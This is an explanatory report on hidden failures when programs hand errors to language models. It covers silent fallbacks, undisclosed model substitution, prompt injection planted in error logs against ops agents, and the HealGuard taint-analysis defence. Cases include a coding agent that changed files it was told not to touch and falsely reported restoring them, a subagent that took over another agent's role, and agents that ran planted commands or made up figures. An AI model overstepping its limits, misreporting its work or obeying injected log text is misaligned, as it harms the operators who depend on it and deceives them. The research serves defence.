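In September 2025, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had restored the file and that a comparison with the saved version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked on the hosting platform, which crashed the service and forced an emergency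 rollback. The developer reported losing several hours. This is the developer's own account, but the agent's claim about the file was easy to check by rerunning the comparison.

The 547 incidents do not show how common such behaviour is. Users can report only the failures they notice, so the data exclude false claims that nobody has discovered. The number of people using the tools without trouble is also unknown.

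### Faults between the model and the harness

Some failures are caused by the model and the harness together. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They examined 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse, drawn from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They found 255 of these bugs, or 8.4%.

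In one case, Codex started a second agent to do part of a job and gave it a copy of the conversation so far. The harness added an instruction for the second agent to treat the next message as its task. The second agent ignored the instruction, took on the first agent's role and started more agents of its own.

Many of the 255 bugs produced a plausible but wrong result instead of an error, so users had no obvious sign of a problem. These bugs are also hard to reproduce because the model may respond differently the next time. Users often asked for a safeguard in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model or were slow to act on the proposal. Such bugs can go unfixed because each side expects the other to fix them.

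Woo and colleagues ran into a similar fault in their coding experiment. In the first round, some folder names contained Korean characters. When Qwen3-32B had to copy one of these names into a tool call, it replaced a Korean character with a marker that opens a new message. The engine then ended the model's turn, and the agent treated the unfinished tool call as the final answer. This happened in 12 of 18 runs with the added error guidance and 3 of 18 without it, so the guidance looked harmful even when the data service was working. The difference disappeared when the researchers renamed the folders and repeated the runs.

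The model also tended to produce the marker on llama.cpp, but that engine forces tool calls to follow a valid format. The call went through with the character missing from the path, so the tool received a valid request for the wrong location.

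## How a recovered failure disappears from view

When a model responds to a failure by inventing a result file, or by returning an invoice date with the day and month swapped, the error count does not rise. Operators depend on that count to find out that something is wrong, so a service that recovers from most of its failures can look healthy while it returns wrong results.

### What happens to the error count

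Suppose that a share *f* of requests raises an exception and that a model then attempts a repair. With *P* as the proceed rate and *C* as the correct rate, the share of all requests that still ends in a visible error is

*E* = *f* × (1 − *P*)

and the share that ends in a wrong result without an error is

*S* = *f* × (*P* − *C*)

In this example, a service receives 1,000 requests, 200 of which fail. Its alarm goes off when more than 10% of requests end in an error. The table compares no recovery with recovery at two sets of rates: GPT-4's in the tests by Sun and colleagues (73.0% and 38.7%), and the best rates in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (38.11% and 28.68%).

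| | No recovery | GPT-4 with Healer | Best HealBench setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 200 | 54 | 124 |
| Wrong results that look normal | 0 | 69 | 19 |
| Correct results after recovery | 0 | 77 | 57 |
| Error rate the operator sees | 20% | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Alarm at 10% | Goes off | Stays quiet | Goes off |

At GPT-4's rates, the customers are better off, because only 123 of them, rather than 200, lack a correct result. But the operator sees an error rate of 5.4% when 12.3% of requests have gone wrong, and the alarm no longer goes off. At the HealBench rates, most failures stay visible and the alarm still goes off.

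An alarm set at a share *a* goes off only when *f* exceeds *a* / (1 − *P*). At GPT-4's rates, a 10% alarm would go off only once 37% of requests failed, and by then about 127 of every 1,000 results would be wrong without any sign of it. At the HealBench rates, it would go off once 16% of requests failed, when about 15 of every 1,000 results would be wrong in this way.

A better model makes this alarm less useful. If 95% of failed requests continued and 90% ended correctly, at most 5% of requests could end in an error, so an alarm set at 10% would never go off. Even if the normal code failed on every request, most customers would still get a correct result, and the operator wouldn't know that the fallback was handling all the requests.

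These numbers illustrate the effect but are not a forecast. The rates come from benchmarks of Python bugs. Real failures also often share a cause, so a model might repair all 200 correctly or get all 200 wrong in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the alarm counts only the errors left after recovery. An alarm that counted every exception before the program called the model would register all 200.

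Completion rates can mislead in the same way. *LDP* (2026) proposes a protocol for messages between agents, with a chain of simpler message formats to fall back on. In a simulation with four kinds of failure, agents using it completed 100% of their tasks, compared with 35% for an existing protocol without fallbacks. The quality of the results dropped by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fallbacks were clearly worth having in this simulation, but an operator who tracked only completion would miss the drop in quality.

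### Faults that users see and monitoring misses

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers define a gray failure as one in which at least one application using a system detects a fault but the system's own monitoring does not. They say, from experience, that gray failure causes most cloud incidents.

In one kind of incident on Azure, virtual machines had severe network problems, caused for example by a driver bug. Azure's monitoring relied on heartbeats, which are regular signals that show a machine is running. The heartbeats went through a program on the host computer instead of the broken network connection, so the machines appeared healthy and Azure took no action until a customer complained.

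The invoice program could fail in the same way. If its monitoring counts uncaught exceptions, it does not count an exception whose handler calls `ask_model`. The fault could then go unnoticed until a supplier complains about a late payment.

Often, though, nobody will complain. Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the application and the monitoring each detect a problem. A believable wrong value falls into the case where neither does, along with a system that works perfectly. The researchers found that minor faults, such as memory leaks, tend to grow until users notice them, and eventually until the system fails completely and the monitoring detects the problem too. A wrong date in a ledger does not grow, so it may never be noticed this way.

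### How fallbacks combine

Many services have several fallbacks in a row. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* lists some that accumulate around an agent, including repeated calls, a cheaper substitute model, a step that repairs malformed output, and an empty default value. The post argues from experience and gives no data, but an invoice service shows how the problem could arise:

1. The company now handles twice as many invoices, and its model provider starts to reject some requests for exceeding the quota. The service waits and tries again, which usually works, so nobody learns that the quota is too small.
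2. When the retries run out, a cheaper model reads the invoice. The service gets an answer, so nobody learns that the main model is unavailable.
3. The cheaper model's reply breaks off before the due date. A repair step adds the missing bracket, so the parser receives valid JSON and raises no exception.
4. The due date is still missing, and the service sets it to thirty days after the issue date. The ledger entry is complete, even though the supplier asked for payment within fourteen days.

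Without the default value, someone would have seen the missing date and looked at the reply. They would have traced the broken reply to the cheaper model, and from there to the quota. Each fallback is a reasonable response to one kind of failure, but together they remove every clue to the original cause.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a case from a personal assistant built on language models. Its evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The assistant had stopped calling its main provider after repeated failures, and other jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota during the day. The fallback provider's reply identified the exhausted quota, but one component wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, a second read only the summary of that error, and a third kept only the code and its standard phrase. The person who received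 the alert therefore had no information to act on.

Sometimes a service gives no sign that a request has failed, so the failure is hidden before any fallback runs. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents with live services that can return an empty result when a search term is not in the service's vocabulary. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with no results. In 11 of these the agent tried another value, and none succeeded. Agents tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", for example, when the accepted term was "it". One agent dropped the search filter and matched 42,619,384 records. In 41% of cases, the silent failure led the agent to tell the user that nothing existed when something did, and in 12% the agent made up a figure.

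A warning may not stop an agent from reporting a faulty result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), the harness checked counts from a data service for consistency and attached a plain warning to those that failed. The agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. A second model, acting as a judge with access to the check's results, flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

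### Answers from a different model

In the invoice example, the company chose its own substitute model. A provider can also switch models, and whether the customer finds out depends on the service. The table below compares Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, three OpenAI documents (*Cyber Safety*, *Cybersecurity checks* and a help page), Gemini CLI's *Model routing* and OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line, and OpenRouter passes requests to models from many companies.

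| Service | What leads to a switch | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, with fallback turned on | An automated safety check declines the request | The response names the model that answered |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Automated monitoring suspects a cyberattack | The API request logs name the model, and a notice appeared at first only in a test version of the Codex command-line program |
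| Codex with GPT-5.6 | The user accepts an offer to retry on a faster, less capable model | The user makes the choice |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity models | No switch, because a blocked request gets an error | The error has the code `cyber_policy` |
| Gemini CLI | The chosen model fails, for example because of a quota | The program asks first by default, but some background calls switch without asking |
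| OpenRouter, with a list of fallback models | By default, any error | The response names the model that answered |

Most of these services disclose a switch, but often in a field that the customer's program has to read. The `ask_model` function returns only a date, so the program discards this information immediately unless its developer also saves the name of the model.

Even a careful developer can miss a refusal or a change of model. When a Claude model declines a request and no fallback is set, the API returns an ordinary successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so monitoring that counts only HTTP errors would miss it. When a fallback model answers, the response contains a block that marks the change of model. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model has declined these requests, so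 their responses don't contain the block, and a program has to check the `model` field or the record of attempts to identify them.

Anthropic's fallback runs only after a safety refusal, so outages and exceeded limits still reach the customer as errors. OpenRouter accepts a setting with the same name and format, but its fallback also runs after outages, exceeded limits and requests that are too long. A developer who moves a program from Anthropic to OpenRouter could start hiding those errors without changing the setting.

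Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Gemini CLI asks before switching models. The routing page says that, by default, the user must approve a switch, while a page on the program's core says that it automatically changes from the "pro" model to the "flash" model when it reaches a rate limit. When background calls switch models without asking, they move from a small model to larger ones, so they are more likely to use up quota than to lower quality.

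Some providers may switch models without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two possible motives. A smaller model costs less to run, and a provider under heavy load may need to send requests elsewhere. Switches are harder to trace when customers buy access through a reseller, because the reseller sits between the customer's request and the model that answers it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that a switch at a reseller may be a configuration mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers and found patterns in the output of some services that were consistent with false claims about the model. These findings don't show whether the main providers do the same.

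A customer cannot detect occasional substitution from a single answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs about 200 answers. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each answer. The test adjusts for any shift common to all the answers, which legitimate settings may cause, and then counts the answers that remain unusual.

The researchers simulated services that sent 10% of requests to another model. In 13 of 16 set-ups, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and it rarely flagged services that made no substitution. In one set-up, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 answers. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so customers cannot use it on models that a company does not release.

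Even a small rate of substitution adds up over an agent's many calls. If a different model answers 10% of calls, a task with 20 calls has an 88% chance of including at least one of its answers. Huang and colleagues make a similar calculation for data centres, where one faulty switch can delay nearly every request if each request sends messages along many routes.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one assistant

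Wu gives the most detailed account of how such failures develop in practice. The assistant in the study has run continuously since March 2026. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers, and sends digests and answers through messaging apps. Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing while every automated indicator was green. They fall into five classes, according to how the error escaped notice:

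| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard text tool stopped at an invalid character, which disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A component used its fallback for five days because a file was not where the code looked |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | The evening digest failed with only a "502" message |
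| Chained fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry report |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The five-day fallback began with a function that looked for a settings file in three places, but on the live system the file was in a fourth. The component switched to a mode without filtering and logged the switch, but nobody read the log entry. A second feature, which was meant to record health scores, needed the same file and never ran. The unit tests passed throughout because their test files were where the programmer expected them.

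Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days, though the lower figure isn't exact, because the paper also mentions a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote some notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The software that runs the agent reads this file for instructions, and any text in it leads the model to answer with a short code if nothing needs attention. Another component removes the code before sending a reply, so all the user's messages got replies, but the replies were empty.

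In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because macOS does not give scheduled jobs full access to disks by default. The tools Wu used to investigate had the same restriction, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as a normal, empty result. Six explanations turned out to be wrong before the operating system's log showed that it had refused access.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, and nearly all of them kept passing. For months, 67 of the checks had always passed because a mistake in a field name left them with no code to run.

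### From an error message to an industry report

One incident began in a nightly job that uses a language model to look for connections between about 290 saved notes. A note taken from the web contained a malformed character that cut short a request to the model, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error.

The function that reported the error wrote its message to the program's standard output. The calling script expected the model's summaries there, so it saved the error messages as summaries. A model then had to find themes across these texts, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

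Wu calls this kind of failure fail-plausible, meaning that a model turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output. Users might still notice a gray failure that monitoring misses, but in a fail-plausible failure they receive a false report that everything is normal. The invoice program would fail this way if a supplier's website returned an error page and `ask_model` took a date from it.

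In another incident, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. Wu argues that the model behaved as trained in these cases and that the system was at fault for giving it unsuitable text. That argument is reasonable for the alert, which had no label to separate it from the conversation. A stronger model might have recognised the 400 errors as failures, but Wu did not test one.

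A fallback can produce false output without a model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a simple text filter took over and presented leftover headings as the review. The job then wrote `"llm": true` in its status file, as it did after every run. The review looked normal enough to go unnoticed for weeks, and anyone who checked the status file would have concluded that a model had written it. Wu classes this as fabrication too, although no model wrote the text.

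### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. In the invented crisis, the trigger was the malformed character. The amplifier was the use of one channel for both error messages and summaries. The concealer was presumably the fluent writing of the final report and the lack of any check on the saved summaries.

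The division helps in deciding what to repair. Removing the bad character would have fixed that night's job, but the next failed request would have put another error message among the summaries. A single change to the script, which sent error messages through a separate channel, prevented this for every kind of failed request. Wu found that whenever a problem came back, the earlier fix had dealt only with the trigger.

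A language-model fallback can both worsen a failure and hide it. In the invoice program, when the parser fails on a date with slashes, the handler passes a guess to the rest of the program, and the guess looks like any other date. Adding that format to the parser fixes this case, but the handler will still pass on a guess when the next unfamiliar format appears.

### How far Wu's findings apply

The study covers one system on one computer with one human operator, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Wu acknowledges that the operator may be unusually attentive, which would increase the share of failures found by reading the output. At a company that sends thousands of automatic replies a day, perhaps nobody reads enough of them to notice a shallow one.

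Wu included only silent failures whose investigations were complete. This leaves out failures that the tests caught early, which largely explains why the tests seem to have found almost nothing. It also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet, so the longest silent failure may well have lasted more than 60 days.

No independent researchers checked the classification. Wu assigned the classes with Claude, the language model that also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. A model's neat account of a failure could make the causes seem clearer than they were, which is a particular concern in a study of plausible false accounts. The reports and code are public, so others can check the dates and counts, but the explanations depend more on judgement.

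*MAESTRO* (2026) provides some support from tests of multi-agent systems, in which 75.17% of failures produced no error signal and became apparent only when someone inspected the output. Missing or incomplete output was the largest group. Unlike Wu's collection, these figures include failures that did produce an error, so they give a better idea of the share of failures that are silent. But they come from test tasks with known answers, and the models used to judge the failures sometimes disagreed about the cause.

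### Harm that comes later

A hidden failure can do more damage once the program has stored its result. Suppose the invoice program checks a supplier's earlier invoices to see whether the supplier writes the day or the month first. If the model misread the date on one of them, the program treats the misread date as evidence. The model is then likely to repeat the mistake on the next invoice, and the agreement makes both dates look more reliable.

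A repair can also leave a changed setting behind. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* describes a case in which the image library Pillow raised an exception because a file ended too early. An agent can avoid the exception by turning on an option that permits incomplete images. But the option applies to the whole program, so Pillow also skips some of its checks on later images. One of those images might be damaged in a way that matters, and Pillow would raise no exception to connect the damage with the earlier repair.

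Defects can also accumulate because nobody reports them. Huang and colleagues warn that if a system hides failed components instead of detecting them, nobody replaces them, and eventually more have failed than the system can tolerate. They describe an Azure storage server that was nearly full. A reporting bug hid this from the software that distributed the data, so the software kept sending the server more. The server crashed, restarted and appeared healthy, so it received more data and crashed again. After several crashes, Azure took it out of service. This put more load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way, until a large part of the storage service went down.

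With a language-model fallback, a program can come to depend on one provider to cover for many small bugs. Each bug costs a little money and occasionally causes a wrong result, so the team has little reason to look for it. If the provider then has an outage, withdraws the model or enforces a quota, all the bugs reappear as exceptions on the same day. Amazon's shipping-speed fallback failed in a similar way when all the caches stopped at once. Wu's evening digest had the same dependence on a smaller scale, and failed only when the fallback had no quota left.

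Hidden fallbacks can also distort the tests that people use to choose between methods. Suppose a developer tries a new date parser on 100 invoices. The parser reads 70 correctly and raises an exception on the other 30, and the language model then reads 27 of those correctly. The measured accuracy is 97%, so the developer concludes that the new parser is excellent. Goedecke had a similar worry about the clustering program, though in that case the fallback would probably have made the intended method look worse.

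The same problem affects comparisons of language models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that undisclosed substitution invalidates benchmarks run through other companies' services. Suppose one model would score 80% on a test and a weaker one would score 50%. If the weaker model answers a tenth of the questions, the result is 77%. That three-point drop could reverse a close comparison, and researchers who repeated the test with a different mix of models would get a different score.

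Disclosed fallbacks cause less trouble if the testing software keeps track of them. *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, can send a question to another Claude model when the first one declines it. Inspect records which model produced each answer, so a researcher can calculate the first model's score without the substitute's answers. The combined score is also useful as a measure of the service customers would receive with the fallback turned on.

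## Attacks through the error path, and limits on what a repair may do

The failures described so far were accidents, but people can also cause errors on purpose. If the program calls a language model when it fails, an outsider who causes an error may influence what the program does next. A repair can also do damage without an attacker, because the repair code can usually do anything the program can.

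### What changes when an error calls a model

A supplier who sends a malformed invoice can make a conventional exception handler run but cannot change its code.

When the error handler calls `ask_model`, the invoice text becomes part of the prompt, so the supplier could include a sentence that the model takes as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a risk wherever models read text from strangers, but error handlers are especially easy to reach because almost anyone can send input that a program cannot process.

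An attacker can also run up costs by deliberately causing errors. The setting that did best on HealBench cost $0.34 per case, so 10,000 malformed requests would cost $3,400 at that price. A service therefore needs a limit on model calls across all requests.

The prompt can also expose private data, because a web service's program state can include passwords, access keys or bank details. The HealBench framework sends the local variables of the paused function, currently up to 8,000 characters per variable and 30,000 in total. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this data leaves the company.

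Sun and colleagues designed Healer to also work with a local model, which keeps the data in-house. However, models small enough to run locally tend to be weaker. In their tests, CodeQwen led to a correct result in 13.0% of cases, about a third of GPT-4's rate. Developers can remove variables with names such as `password` from the prompt, but a secret may also appear in an error message or in an object with a harmless name.

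HealBench runs healing code inside the paused process, with the same privileges. If the invoice program can edit the ledger and schedule payments, so can its healing code. A supplier whose text reaches the prompt might then influence code that has access to the company's accounts. `ask_model` is much safer in this respect because it can only return a date, so a planted instruction can at worst make that date wrong.

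### Misleading agents that read error logs

The experiments with Healer and HealBench did not include an attacker. The best evidence on attacks comes from agents that look after a company's computer systems, which vendors call AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents diagnose faults by reading telemetry (the logs, error counts and other records that software produces about itself), and may also fix them.

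*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that outsiders can mislead such agents through telemetry. The researchers sent requests that caused errors in applications, which recorded some of the request text. This text gave a believable but false explanation of the error, which led the agents to choose a harmful remedy. The attack needed no prior knowledge of the system.

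Koetzle and Pasquini report in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on average, and 82% of the time against the most sophisticated agent running GPT-4.1. They also tested three prompt-injection filters. Two missed every attack and the third missed 85%, probably because the planted text did not resemble the attacks the filters had been trained to recognise.

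Before the agent reads the telemetry, the team's defence, AIOpsShield, removes text that came from users. This is practical because an application produces a limited set of messages with a known structure, so developers can work out which parts an outsider can write. With AIOpsShield, all the attacks failed and the agents did their normal work almost as well as before. But Pasquini and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

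AIOpsShield also depends on the agent not needing the users' text. An agent investigating server errors can usually do without what somebody typed into a form, but the invoice program needs the date, which is part of the supplier's text. Its developers can keep everything in the invoice except the date line out of the prompt.

### A later test with eight models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that could read cloud logs and run commands. Shah planted commands in 32 logs or similar records and ran each model on each record five times, for 160 trials per model. Another 10 records contained realistic errors but no attack, for 50 more trials per model. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

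| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it after an instruction not to execute fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
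| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for harmless records suggest that some agents are too ready to act even when nobody is attacking them. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of the 50 trials. Some of these records described how somebody had already resolved an incident, and Shah included them to see whether models would repeat the steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials. Running no planted commands in 160 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

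The instruction not to execute fixes reduced the rate to zero or close to it for most models, and none of them ran dangerous commands on harmless records. But an agent that follows this instruction cannot repair anything. If its job is only to diagnose faults, it is safer to withhold the tools for changing the system, so that the agent can't make changes even if it ignores the instruction.

Shah recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, requiring a person to confirm any change, and having ordinary code check each command before it runs. Microsoft's filter caught only one of the 32 texts planted in the logs and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

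These rates may be higher than those in practice, because Shah wrote all the test records by hand and many real agents have fewer powers. Shah also used pattern matching to identify dangerous commands, but did not check how accurate the matching was.

Comparing logs with other telemetry can help catch false log entries if an attacker can influence only one kind of record. But a burst of malformed requests also raises the error count and appears in the request history, so all three records would be consistent even though the attacker invented the cause named in the log. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds that a model's summary is unsafe to act on if nobody can trace it to particular log lines and times. Someone who looked up those lines might notice that the explanation came from a user's request.

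### Harmful repairs without an attacker

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* documents four repairs with harmful side effects, though nobody had tried to mislead the models:

| Project | What failed | What the healing code did | Would a passing test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| qutebrowser, a web browser | The ad blocker could not read its cached filter data | Deleted the cache file, then reported the error | No, the test checks only the error message |
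| Pillow | A library called `olefile` was missing | Tried to install the library by starting another program | Not unless the test watches for new programs |
| A program that handles web cookies | The code treated a collection of cookies as a dictionary | Copied the cookies correctly, then printed their names and values | Not unless the test checks the printed output |
| Pillow | An image file ended too early | Turned on the setting that permits incomplete images | Not unless the test also loads a damaged image afterwards |

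Only the qutebrowser case has direct evidence that the test missed the side effect. The researchers checked separately whether the file still existed and found that two agents, Healer and mini-SWE-agent, had deleted it. The developers' fix reports the error and leaves the cache alone. The other answers in the last column follow from what each repair did.

The installation failed, but it would have been a serious side effect if it had worked, because an installed package remains after the run and adds code that nobody on the project has reviewed. The published instructions for the agents forbid `subprocess`, the Python module that the healing code used to start the installer, but nothing in the prompt can enforce them.

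Cookies often contain session data that lets a website recognise a logged-in user. Anyone who can read the program's output might be able to use that data. The researchers found no sign that the values reached an outsider, but companies often copy program output into logs that many employees and tools can read.

As with the Pillow setting, a repair can affect far more of the program than the step that failed. In the researchers' illustrative example, a function called `get_ipython` is missing. A careless repair adds a substitute to Python's built-in functions, which makes it available throughout the process. A better one sets a single local variable to `None`, which is all the next line needs.

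### How HealGuard checks a repair

HealGuard, by the same researchers, treats everything a repair changes as untrusted and checks whether it reaches an operation that the developers want to protect. It uses taint analysis, a security technique that tracks whether values from an untrusted source reach a sensitive operation. The check has five steps:

1. Developers list the protected operations. For each one they also name a key input, the value that decides what the operation does. When a program deletes a file, the key input is the file's path. For a security check, it is the condition that determines whether the check runs.
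2. The model writes its healing code in HealCore, a subset of Python. HealCore leaves out features that make code hard to analyse, such as running text as code, defining functions or classes, and reaching into Python's internals. It also permits imports only from a list of standard modules. HealGuard rejects any other code before it runs.
3. The healing code runs, and HealGuard marks the values it changed.
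4. Static taint analysis examines the program's source code for a path from a marked value to a key input. If it finds one, HealGuard rejects the repair and raises the original exception. If it can show that there is no path, the program continues. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", and the program continues with the dynamic check turned on.
5. Dynamic taint analysis works while the program runs. Just before a protected operation, a wrapper checks whether its key input may depend on a marked value. If so, it raises an exception and the operation does not take place.

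HealGuard marks the set of locations

Δ = { *x* : before(*x*) ≠ after(*x*) } ∪ *W*

where before(*x*) and after(*x*) are the values at location *x* before and after the repair, and *W* is the set of locations that the healing code wrote to. Including *W* means that HealGuard marks a variable even if the repair gives it the value it already had. Any value that the program later calculates from a marked value becomes marked too, and each mark shows which repair it came from.

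The safety definition is

*e* ⊨ φ ⟺ for every *s* in *S*(*e*), τ(*s*) = ∅

Here *e* is one run of the program, φ is the safety policy, *S*(*e*) is the set of uses of protected operations in that run, and τ(*s*) is the set of marks on the key input of a use *s*. A run is safe if no protected operation receives a key input that depends on a repair.

This definition does not require the repair to be correct. Suppose the developers of the invoice program protect `schedule_payment`, with the payment date as its key input:

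```python
due = issued + timedelta(days=30)
schedule_payment(supplier, amount, due)
```

If a repair supplied `issued`, `due` is marked as well, and HealGuard blocks the payment whether the date is 3 April or 4 March. If the developers choose `amount` as the key input, HealGuard allows the payment with either date. The developers have to decide which values a repair may influence, and for payments it seems sensible to exclude both `due` and `amount`.

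HealGuard also follows only direct use of a value:

```python
if due < date.today():
    fee = 50
```

The repaired date determines whether the program charges a fee, but `fee` is not marked because its value, 50, comes from the source code. Developers therefore have to name the condition itself when they protect a security check.

### The Pillow setting, step by step

Pillow normally verifies checksums in some image files to detect changed data, but it can skip this check when the setting `LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES` is on. Developers declare the check as a protected operation and name the test of this setting as its key input.

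An image then ends too early, Pillow raises an exception, and the model replies with this healing code:

```python
ImageFile.LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES = True
```

HealGuard would reject the code if it had to import `ImageFile` from Pillow, because Pillow is not a standard module. But if `ImageFile` is already available in the paused function, the code is an ordinary assignment and HealCore permits it. The setting changes from `False` to `True`, and HealGuard marks it.

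Static analysis should now find that Pillow reads the marked setting before it verifies a checksum. HealGuard then rejects the repair and raises the original exception, but the setting stays on because HealGuard does not undo changes. If the invoice program catches the exception, sets this image aside and continues, Pillow can skip checksum verification for every later image. The dynamic check would not detect this, because it runs only after an "unknown" verdict. The program would be safer if it stopped or restored the old setting before continuing.

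If static analysis cannot follow the setting through Pillow's code, the verdict is "unknown" and the program continues. When the next image arrives, the wrapper finds that the condition depends on a repair and raises an exception before Pillow can skip the check.

This trace follows the design, but the published implementation might miss a setting stored inside `ImageFile` because it records changed variable names but not every changed attribute of an object. The researchers do not claim that HealGuard blocked this repair or any of the other three.

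HealCore should reject the attempted installation, because `subprocess` is not on the list of permitted modules. Deleting the cache file is harder to prevent, because the list in the agents' instructions includes `os` and `pathlib`, which can both delete files. Taint analysis starts only after the healing code has run, when the file may already be gone. Printing a cookie needs no import, so HealGuard could flag it only if the developers had declared printing a protected operation.

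### How well HealGuard worked

The researchers first built 684 test cases around 62 real repairs. In half of them, a value from the repair reached a protected operation. HealGuard flagged all 342 of these unsafe cases, but it also flagged 234 of the 342 safe ones.

Most of the false alarms came from the dynamic check. Static analysis flagged 177 unsafe cases and 12 safe ones. The dynamic check then caught the remaining 165 unsafe cases but also flagged 222 safe ones, because it assumes a value depends on the repair unless it can show otherwise. In one example, the static analysis could not follow a repaired header name through a function from an outside library, so the wrapper blocked the operation that used the result.

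The detection rate was perfect only because the test differed from the design. The test ran the dynamic check on all 495 cases that static analysis had allowed. The records list all of them as cases where static analysis had shown that no path existed, which was wrong for 165. Under the design, the program continues without a dynamic check after such a verdict. If followed as written, the design would have caught only 177 of the 342 unsafe cases (52%), though with only 12 false alarms.

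The researchers also compared HealGuard's decisions with manual labels on two sets of real repairs: all 265 runs by mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.6-Terra, and a selection of 30 cases.

| Cases | Unsafe | Unsafe and flagged | Safe | Safe but flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 342 | 342 | 342 | 234 | 59% |
| Complete set of runs | 17 | 17 | 248 | 49 | 26% |
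| Selected cases | 26 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 87% |

The last column, precision, depends heavily on how common unsafe cases are. In the selection of 30, HealGuard flagged every case, so it did not distinguish safe repairs from unsafe ones. Its precision was still 87%, because 26 of the 30 were unsafe.

In general, if *u* is the share of cases that are unsafe, *r* the share of unsafe cases that HealGuard flags, and *q* the share of safe cases that it flags by mistake, then

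precision = *u* × *r* / (*u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *q*)

HealGuard flagged every unsafe case in these tests, so *r* is 1. Among the constructed cases, *u* was 50% and *q* was 68%, which gives a precision of 59%. In the complete set of runs, *q* was lower, at 20%, but precision was only 26% because just 6.4% of the runs were unsafe. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, it would have been 83%. If 1% of a company's repairs were unsafe and the other rates stayed the same, only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

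Seventeen unsafe runs are also too few to show that HealGuard catches nearly all unsafe repairs. A system that missed 16% of them would have a 5% chance of catching all 17. The researchers do not report how many people labelled the runs or whether the labellers knew HealGuard's decisions.

### What the blocking would cost

Across all 12 combinations of agent and model on HealBench, 545 runs passed their tests. The researchers report that HealGuard flagged 95 of these, or 17.4%, but nobody determined how many of the 95 repairs were unsafe. Each of the two analyses flags 95 test-passing runs by itself, and the more detailed results imply that together they flag 167, or 31%.

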